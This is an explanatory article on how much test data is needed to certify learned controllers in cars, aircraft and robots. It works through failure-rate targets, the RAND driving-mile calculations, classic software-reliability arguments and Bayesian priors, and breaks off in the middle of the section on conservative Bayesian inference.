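# How much data is needed to certify a learned controller: safety evidence for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots

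## What certifying a learned controller involves and what data is used for

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next. It turns sensor readings into steering and braking in a car, movements of the control surfaces in an aircraft, and motions of wheels and joints in a robot. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, as equations and rules that a colleague can read and check. A learned controller is software that does the same job, but its behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody has written down the rule by which it brakes or turns. Before people rely on a machine with a learned controller, someone has to show that it fails rarely enough, and most of the evidence for that is also data.

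A hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes along aisles where people also walk. It has cameras and range sensors, drives at up to two metres per second, and must not hit anyone.

### Policies and how they learn

Control theorists describe such a machine as a loop. At time step $t$ the machine is in a state $x_t$: for the robot, its own position and speed and those of the people nearby. The controller picks an action $a_t = \pi(x_t)$, here a speed for each wheel. The function $\pi$ from states to actions goes by the name of policy. The next state then follows as

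$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the physics and $w_t$ for everything unpredictable, such as a patch of oil or a worker who turns round. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, define safety on this loop: from any permitted starting state, the machine must stay out of a set of unsafe states for a given number of steps. They add that when the disturbances have no upper limit, safety generally has no yes-or-no answer, only a probability below 1. A worker can always step out from behind a rack too late for any brakes. Nobody can therefore certify that the robot will never strike a person, only that a strike is less probable than some limit.

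Engineers can train a policy from data in two main ways. In imitation learning, people perform the task, for instance by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy's weights (its internal numbers) until its actions match theirs in the recorded situations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, which is a score that the engineers define. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, gave a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. After training only in simulation, their model succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that was not used in training.

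Engineers try to make a reward reflect the safety requirements, but the two are not the same. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the warehouse robot, in which a delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in hazardous zones and avoid an obstacle. The last two requirements conflict with the first, so the engineers have to decide how large the reward's penalty for a violation should be. Casablanca and colleagues point out that even methods built for this purpose generally encourage safer behaviour without giving a figure for how often unsafe behaviour still occurs.

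An "end-to-end" driving system uses one network to map camera images to steering and speed. The older design uses separate modules to find objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers can test each module against its own requirement. An end-to-end network has fewer intermediate results to check, so more of the evidence has to come from the driving itself. Few machines are controlled entirely by learned components, however. Tang and colleagues' model chooses only the next position of the robot's gripper, and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

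### Certification, approval and the safety case

Certification in the strict sense is an authority's formal finding that a product meets set requirements. For aircraft, the authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a process that starts with how a function could fail. The severity of those failures determines the function's Development Assurance Level, and with it the safety requirements that the developers must meet. Approval is a broader term that covers any permission to operate a machine for a stated use, with or without a certificate.

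In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the aviation regulator EASA says it will at first accept no learned components at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft, A and B. The paper covers only models whose weights stay frozen after approval, and it excludes reinforcement learning. A proposed new issue of the paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. These papers are guidance, not law. In a separate proposal, EASA has drafted detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

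Where no detailed standard fits, approval is usually based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the common practice in safety-critical industries of showing conformance to a standard clause by clause. For novel technology, the trend is to set a high-level objective and let developers show how they meet it, as in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

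Bloomfield and colleagues' version of a safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that it strikes a person in fewer than one mission in 100,000, and part of the evidence would be a long series of test missions without a strike. They also ask the writers to record "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might not hold. A report of a strike from another site would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim is false. Finding out that every test took place on a dry floor would be an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the grounds for believing the claim without showing that it is false. Much of the work on data in a safety case is finding and removing undercutting defeaters.

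### Why established software certification fits badly

The aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to link each written requirement to a detailed design, the design to lines of code, and the code back to the requirements. Tests must then exercise the code, including every branch at the stricter levels. Suppose the robot's braking rule were written by hand, so that it brakes if a person is within two metres. That requirement would lead to one line of code with two branches. A test with a person at 1.9 metres and another at 2.1 metres would cover both, and a reviewer could see that nothing else in the program interferes.

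If a network of ten million weights replaces that line, the code that runs it is short and generic, little more than multiplication and addition in a loop. A single camera image may exercise nearly all of that code, so full code coverage reveals almost nothing about what the robot will do with the next image. The requirement still exists, but no identifiable group of weights implements "within two metres". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) states that no detailed design leads from the requirements to the weights and, quoting an earlier aviation report, calls the link between them "statistical rather than deterministic".

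EASA calls a system deterministic if identical inputs give identical outputs. A frozen network normally meets that definition unless its designers have made it draw its actions at random. The same paper treats a trained network as non-deterministic, so that repeating a test would not settle what it does, but this is too strong for frozen models. Even so, a repeatable result for one image gives no assurance about a slightly different image, because no readable rule connects the two.

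EASA would keep written requirements for the whole system but replace the lower layers with what it calls learning assurance. Developers would show that their data is correct, complete and representative, that they controlled the learning process, and that the model performs well on new data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) gives as its reason that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. Data thus takes over part of the role of readable code, and it matters a great deal which data is used for which purpose.

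### Four uses of data

Developers use training data to set the controller's weights. EASA distinguishes this from validation data, which developers use to tune choices such as the number of layers. Because both shape the controller, neither can count as independent evidence about it. In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed data set, since the simulator produces new situations as the policy acts. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the usual data sets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests, and verification. An independent team draws up the verification plan.

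Once the weights are fixed, engineers use calibration data to set thresholds or error bounds. Suppose the robot's vision network scores each image for the presence of a person, and the robot brakes when the score is above a threshold. Engineers can take 1,000 fresh images of people and set the threshold so that 999 of them score above it. They can also measure the error in the network's distance estimates on fresh recordings and add that margin to the braking distance. Using training images would make both results unreliable, because the network usually does better on them than it will in service, and the margin would be too small.

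Test data is used to judge the finished controller, including its threshold and margin. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, divides this data into two sets. Developers use an internal test set while they work. A separate verification set is kept hidden from them and used only after they have declared the model fit for release, because developers can always train away a single known failure. If the robot misses a worker kneeling beside a pallet, they can add that scene to the training set, and the next version will pass it while still missing a worker kneeling beside a ladder.

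The York guidance also recommends that the verification team look for conditions that make the model fail. This is good practice, but it produces a different kind of evidence from a count of failures in ordinary use. If half the test scenes show kneeling workers but only one in 5,000 real encounters does, the share of failures in the test does not measure the robot's failure rate in ordinary use. An assessor needs both kinds of evidence and has to keep them separate.

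Monitoring data, the last of the four, is collected in service after approval. According to EASA, regulators should ask how the operator detects declining performance, drift in the data, incidents and unexpected behaviour. For the robot, this would include near misses and emergency stops. This data comes too late for the first approval, but it can support extending or withdrawing that approval. Monitoring data is different from a safety monitor, which is a separate component that overrides the controller at the moment of danger.

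### Why training data cannot double as a test

A policy with millions of weights can fit its training situations closely without learning anything that carries over to others. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that high test scores can conceal this failure. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks for robots that follow written instructions. Its test tasks use the same instructions, objects and scenes as the training tasks, with only tiny shifts in where the objects start. Leading policies succeed on them more than 90% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, success rates fell, in many cases to zero. When they removed the bottle that the robot was meant to pick up, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's movements.

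Newer results show that the standard score can rank policies in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues compare their model, trained by reinforcement learning, with π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. Their model scores 74.4% on the standard tasks, well below the best policies trained by imitation. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeds in 57.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 0.75%. The π0.5 figures come from earlier publications rather than a side-by-side run, and they measure task completion, not injuries. But a gap of that size leaves little doubt that a policy can score well on near-copies of its training data and still fail almost completely on other tasks.

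Reusing test data to choose between controllers makes the results misleading, even if no controller has memorised the data. Suppose there are 100 candidate controllers for the warehouse robot, and each would strike a test dummy in one mission out of 100. Each has a 37% chance of completing 100 missions without a strike, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 37 of them will have clean records. If the developers pick one of these and report its record, the record is accurate but provides almost no evidence that the controller is safe. Only new missions that were not used in the choice can show how the controller performs.

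### Failure rates and the data they demand

A failure rate is the probability of a defined failure per unit of use, so both the failure and the unit must be stated. For the robot, suppose the failure is any contact with a person and the unit is a six-minute mission. One contact per 100,000 missions is then one per 10,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 50 robots working 16 hours a day would make contact with someone about every twelve days.

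The confidence level describes how strict a test is. Suppose an assessor approves the robot if it completes 300 missions without a strike. A robot whose true rate is one strike in 100 missions would pass with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, and one with a higher rate would pass less often. Passing therefore supports the claim "at most one strike in 100 missions" at 95% confidence. This does not mean that the robot is safe with 95% probability. That probability would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

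That calculation multiplies 300 equal probabilities, which is valid only if the missions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that the outcome of one mission carries no information about the outcome of another, and that every mission comes from the same mix of situations. If the robot runs all 300 in one aisle, past the same two workers on the same morning, the test provides far less information than 300 independent missions would. Recorded data raises the same problem. The statistical guarantee of Casablanca and colleagues assumes state transitions sampled independently across the whole state space, but in an ordinary driving log each state depends on the one before.

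The mix of situations in the data should match the robot's operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, lighting and tasks for which it is approved. Standards call these conditions the operational design domain, and EASA wants the definition to state how often values occur as well as their range. The evidence for a robot approved only for daylight and dry floors does not cover its use at night.

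Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered the data and those in which the machine works. It can arise even when the machine operates within its written limits. For example, if a warehouse hires seasonal staff who push tall trolleys, a robot there may meet shapes that no test contained, even though the floor, light and speeds stay within bounds. EASA calls this "novelty", meaning data that falls inside the stated conditions only because the description of those conditions lacks a parameter.

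Even with perfect sampling, safer robots take longer to assess because they fail less often. In a trial of 1,000 missions, a robot that averages one strike per 100,000 missions has a 99% chance of a clean record, and one ten times safer has a 99.9% chance, so an assessor can hardly tell them apart. Showing with 95% confidence that the strike rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 missions without a strike, or five years of work for a single robot at 16 hours a day. For fatal car crashes, the same reasoning leads to hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

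## Choosing a target failure rate and calculating the testing it demands

The amount of testing a learned controller needs depends first on which failure the assessor counts and how often people will tolerate it. Accepted failure rates, and the units used to express them, differ widely between roads, aircraft and factories.

### Target rates in driving, aviation and industry

The usual benchmark for cars is the record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used US figures for 2013. That year, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 7,000 years to cover the average distance per death.

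Aviation regulators set the limit themselves and measure it in flight hours. Under European rules, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means it occurs at most once in a billion flight hours on average, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. Sassofia explains the term as not expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

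They also noted that the American version of the figure, in a 1988 circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), left out software faults. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has since replaced that circular. Littlewood and Strigini object that a limit derived from a risk analysis has to cover every failure, including design failures. The objection matters a great deal for a learned controller, because software does not wear out and nearly all its failures come from design.

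Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails when called on. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the range as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 at level 1 and ten times lower at each higher level, down to 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For functions that act continuously, such as a robot's steering, the ranges are per hour, and level 4 means between one dangerous failure in a billion hours and one in 100 million.

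At an average of 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is one per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough because the driving figure covers road deaths from all causes, while the aviation figure covers a single kind of aircraft failure. But borrowing a target from the wrong industry could easily change the amount of testing required by a factor of a hundred or more.

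### A human benchmark or an absolute limit

A relative target, which engineers call positive risk balance, requires the machine to do no worse than the people it replaces. It suits tasks in which people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot might lower the risk.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts the human benchmark as a minimum but finds it surprisingly hard to apply. The human average includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and storms, so it is not a fair comparison for a new robotaxi with airbags and automatic emergency braking that drives slowly on good roads in mild weather. An average can also hide who gets hurt. In Koopman's thought experiment, automated cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school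 zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Hardly anyone would accept that fleet, even though its death rate would be well below that of human drivers.

Koopman would therefore require several conditions at once, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. A separate safety claim about child pedestrians, for example, needs a longer test, because their deaths are much rarer than road deaths in general.

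An absolute limit is the number of harms people will tolerate divided by the amount of use. For the fleet of 50 warehouse robots, a contact every twelve days may be tolerable if it is only a nudge from a slow machine, but serious injuries need a stricter limit. The fleet completes about 2.9 million missions a year, so if the operator will accept one serious injury in ten years, the limit is about one in 29 million missions. An absolute limit is the practical choice for the warehouse because it probably has no reliable record of how often human drivers of similar trucks hurt people.

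Someone still has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and the answer may be a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software can be less reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

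### The failure-free test

Once the target is set, the smallest test that can support it is one without any failure. Let $p$ be the limit on the probability of failure per unit of use. A controller exactly at the limit completes $n$ independent units without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants such a controller to pass with a probability of only $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence level:

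$$(1-p)^n = 1-C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, so the test needs about $3/p$ units. It needs $4.6/p$ at 99% confidence and only $0.7/p$ at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components. At 50% confidence, a controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes the test half the time.

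| Claim | Failure-free test at 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot touches a person in at most 1 of 100,000 missions | 300,000 missions | 5 years for one robot |
| Robot seriously injures a person in at most 1 of 29 million missions | 88 million missions | 30 years for 50 robots |
| Car has at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Shutdown function fails in at most 1 of 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | depends on how fast engineers can simulate demands |
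| Aircraft function fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one aircraft |

The calculation for cars assumes RAND's hypothetical test fleet, which drives day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would still need 340 years. In general, the test has to last three times as long as the period in which one failure is tolerable, so an operator who can accept one serious injury per decade has to observe the same fleet for three decades.

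A failure during the test need not end it, if the plan allows for some. With up to $k$ failures permitted, $n$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-C.$$

At 95% confidence this gives about $4.7/p$ with one permitted failure and $6.3/p$ with two. The robot would need 474,000 missions with at most one contact, or 630,000 with at most two. The assessor has to fix the number of permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives an unsafe controller several chances to pass.

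Engineers usually repair the fault, and the repaired controller is a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that testing can rule this out only through another long run without failure.

The shortest test the formula allows has low statistical power, meaning that a system that is good enough will probably not pass unless it is far safer than required. A controller exactly at the limit passes a 95% test only 5% of the time, as intended, but one that is twice as safe passes only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

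### Measuring a death rate and comparing it with the human one

Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate. If a fleet has $x$ failures in $n$ miles, the estimated rate is $x/n$. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, so a 95% confidence interval extends $1.96\sqrt{x}/n$ to either side of the estimate. Relative to the estimate, that is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. To bring it down to a fraction $\delta$ when the true rate is $\lambda$, the fleet needs

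$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ failures}, \qquad n = \frac{x}{\lambda} \text{ miles}.$$

Measuring the death rate with a precision of 20% requires $x = 96$ deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died, which would take RAND's 100 cars 400 years.

A regulator may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car is safer than a human driver. For this Kalra and Paddock use a significance test, which starts from the assumption that the car is no better and rejects it only if the observed rate is clearly lower than the human rate $H$. Two errors are possible. With probability $\alpha$, the test declares a car safer when it is only as safe as a human driver, and with probability $\beta$ it misses a real improvement. The power is $1-\beta$. For a car with a true rate of $\lambda$, the required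 distance is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{H-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution: 1.645 for 95% confidence, 0.842 for 80% power and 0 for 50% power.

If an automated car's death rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 per 100 million miles, the formula gives 5 billion miles for 50% power, or about 225 years for the test fleet. Over that distance, one would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the automated car. A count of 43 is just low enough to be statistically significant, but the actual count will be higher about half the time by chance, and the test will then fail to show that the car is safer. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years.

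The size of the improvement has a strong effect. If the car is better by a fraction $A$, so that $\lambda=(1-A)H$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1-A)\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{A^2 H}.$$

Because $A$ is squared in the denominator, showing a 5% improvement instead of a 20% one raises the required distance from 11 billion to 215 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show. The normal approximation is poor below about 30 failures, but an exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a car that halves the death rate.

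Kalra and Paddock mention that regulators could require fewer miles if they only wanted to know that a car was not much worse than a human driver, because they could then use a non-inferiority test. If the permitted margin is 20% and the car is in fact 20% better, the gap in the denominator doubles and the distance falls to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles. However, a car somewhat worse than a human driver could also pass.

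### How the choice of failure changes the budget

The same formulas give much smaller distances for injuries and crashes. These are RAND's results at 95% confidence, with the time for its fleet of 100 cars in brackets:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show by failure-free driving that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
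| Estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Each row requires the same number of events for every type of failure: none in the first, 96 in the second and about 99 in the third. The distance required depends on how often the failure occurs. Reported injuries are 71 times as frequent as deaths and reported crashes 174 times, so counting them instead of deaths reduces the required distance by the same factors.

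A developer can thus make an otherwise infeasible test feasible by counting crashes instead of deaths, but the result then supports only a claim about crashes. Extending it to deaths requires assuming that the same share of crashes is fatal for automated cars as for human drivers. There is little reason to expect this, because alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the US, according to Kalra and Paddock, and it does not impair software. Fatal crashes in automated cars will have other causes, and they could be rarer or more common relative to minor collisions.

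When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two involving an injury and none a death. An outside comparison found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but was inconclusive on injuries and deaths. By the failure-free formula, 1.3 million miles without a death shows only that the rate is below 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human figure. Trained operators were also almost always at the wheel to prevent the worst outcomes. Driverless fleets have since covered far greater distances.

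### The earlier case against testing aircraft software to its target

Two papers had made the same argument for aircraft more than twenty years before RAND. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and published their paper in 1993. They start from an apparent paradox. A program is either correct or incorrect for a given input, so it seems odd to speak of its failure rate. But the inputs come from an unpredictable world, so the failures occur at unpredictable times. If the program runs $K$ times an hour and each run fails with a constant probability $p$, the probability of a failure within $t$ hours is

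$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

This model applies equally well to a frozen neural network and to handwritten code. If a controller makes ten decisions a second and its permitted probability of failure over a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, each decision may fail with a probability of at most $2.8\times10^{-15}$.

Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Butler and Finelli calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good one and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

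Engineers had hoped to avoid such waiting times with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found and repaired so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. Extending the trend, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Early on, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure achieved; 90 failures later, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed.

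Engineers also hoped that redundancy would reduce the testing needed, but this depends on redundant programs failing independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, and with independence it would support the much stronger claim for the whole system. However, programmers make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing cannot establish whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once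 in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Networks trained on the same data may also fail together, since the same rare situation may be missing from all their training.

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Their observer begins with no knowledge at all, so that every failure rate $\lambda$ seems equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours, $e^{-\lambda t}$, over that density gives

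$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first. They admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from an observer who, after seeing 1,000 hours without failure, gives a system even odds of running for a million. In their examples, the observer must already have put the chance of a million-hour run at 46% to 50% before the test. The test adds at most about four percentage points, so nearly all of the observer's confidence has to come from other sources.

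*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. It rejects many readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have lowered the limit by making very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the program that judges each result, are correct.

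Industrial standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The standard also prescribes good development practices for each level. Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that its users still do not agree on what failure rate they can claim after following these practices.

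### What the calculations assume

All these numbers hold only if the software, its surroundings and the benchmark stay the same, and if the miles are independent. In December 2025, safety engineers examined the RAND study in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on the System Safety mailing list. Koopman (2025) wrote that every software update, perhaps one a week, potentially invalidates earlier experience. Chambers (2025) went further, writing that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours.

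Taken literally, Chambers's rule would make road testing nearly useless. RAND's fleet drives about 420,000 miles a week. If only the miles driven by the current week's version count, a week without a death supports an upper limit of 710 deaths per 100 million miles, about 650 times the human rate. The rule is too strict for an update that leaves most of the driving unchanged, but a developer who wants to keep counting the old miles needs evidence that most of the driving is in fact unchanged.

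Conditions of use also change when a fleet moves to a new city or enters its first winter. RAND's benchmark covers every road and every motor vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. That benchmark suits a car that can drive anywhere a person can, but the human rate on certain streets would be the right comparison for a car restricted to them.

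The formula contains only the number of miles or missions, so it is easy to overlook the assumption that they are independent. Suppose low sun shines through the loading door of the warehouse on one day in 100. On those days it blinds the robot's camera, and the robot hits someone in one mission out of 1,000. On all other days the robot hits no one. Its average rate is one in 100,000 missions, exactly at the limit. One robot that runs 300,000 missions over five years will meet about 19 such days and has a 6% chance of hitting no one, close to the intended 5%. If the developer runs the same 300,000 missions in a single week with 270 robots, there is a 93% chance that the sun never shines in and the robots pass the test. Using more machines to shorten a test is safe only if they also meet the full variety of conditions.

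The human benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known, but they note that one year's data gives only an estimate and that many injuries and crashes go unreported. They give estimated true rates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, against 77 and 190 reported. A company that records every contact and compares its total with the reported crash rate will therefore look about twice as bad as it is.

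Human driving also gets safer. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raises the failure-free distance required from 173 million to 275 million miles. Which drivers are used for comparison matters as much. Removing the 41% of fatal crashes that involve alcohol would lower the human rate to very roughly 0.64 and raise the distance to about 470 million miles. Koopman warned on the mailing list that companies have an incentive to pick whichever baseline makes them look safest.

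### The 2025 dispute over the RAND study

Koopman called the study dated because of these problems. Ladkin (2025), who had started the thread, did not think its questions or arithmetic were dated and expected a Bayesian version to give similar results. Ladkin objected that the study cited neither of the 1993 papers.

Jones (2025) was much more critical. He argued that RAND's researchers had put simplistic assumptions into a basic formula, apparently to support a conclusion they had already chosen, and had failed to connect their numbers to human accidents. The last charge is wrong, since the benchmarks are the national figures for 2013. His objection to assuming only 100 cars was better. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, so he called the figure of 400 years silly.

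The fleet size is arbitrary, and it affects the 400 years but not the 8.8 billion miles. Strigini replied that RAND had asked how to show that a car is safe enough before mass use, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass use. At human drivers' fatality rate, about 96 people would die over the 8.8 billion miles. Strigini compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but at certification nobody can tell from those statistics whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

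Strigini (2025) also conceded that the assumption of unchanging software and conditions is normally wrong. He defended the calculation as a best case that shows how overoptimistic a claim is, since people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence. This use is sound because ten million miles without a death cannot support a rate below 30 per 100 million even if every mile is independent and the software never changes, and real conditions only weaken the claim. But the calculation alone cannot confirm that a target has been met. For example, 275 million miles without a death would not be enough if half of them came from an older version of the software.

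Strigini's own reservation is that RAND treats the car as if only its mileage were known. Any developer would take many precautions that give some confidence in the vehicle before it drives at all, so he considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

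## Adding evidence from before the test, and keeping it after a change

Bayes' theorem shows how much a test should add to the confidence an assessor already has. The assessor states how probable each failure rate is, then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the test result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the warehouse robot touches a person either once in a million missions or once in 10,000, and that design reviews and simulation make the assessor 80% sure of the lower rate. The robot then completes 30,000 missions without contact. A robot with the lower rate would do this 97% of the time, and one with the higher rate 5% of the time. The products are 0.776 and 0.010. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.786, gives the lower rate a new probability of 98.7%.

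More generally, let $X$ be the unknown failure rate and $F$ the distribution that describes the assessor's beliefs about it before the test, known as the prior. Suppose the test gives $k$ failures in $n$ units of use. The chance that a system with failure rate $x$ would produce this result is proportional to the likelihood $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$. The probability that the rate is within a limit $p$ is then

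$$\Pr(X \le p \mid \text{result}) = \frac{\int_0^p L(x)\,dF(x)}{\int_0^1 L(x)\,dF(x)}.$$

This is the posterior confidence, the probability that the system meets the limit. Most people want to know this probability, and the confidence level of a failure-free test doesn't provide it. But the posterior confidence holds only for someone who accepts the prior.

### Why a convenient prior is dangerous

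A real failure rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so the formula requires a probability distribution over all possible rates. Few assessors have evidence for a full distribution, so they often pick a standard one. The uniform prior treats every rate as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Both are regarded as neutral. The uniform prior requires 275 million miles without a death to support, with 95% posterior confidence, the claim that a car kills no more often than human drivers do. RAND's classical calculation gives the same figure. The Jeffreys prior requires 176 million miles, and the difference of 99 million comes only from the choice of prior.

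Neither prior is neutral. The uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to the car killing someone at least once every two miles on average, which no engineer believes of a vehicle ready for the road.

The choice of prior matters less once there are many failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated the distance autonomous vehicles would need to drive to show a death rate 20% below human drivers' rate if 43 people died during the test. The uniform prior gives 6.40 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior 6.33 billion, a difference of 1%. With one death or none, as is usual when someone has to approve a new system, the data is too weak to correct a bad prior.

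### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta.$$

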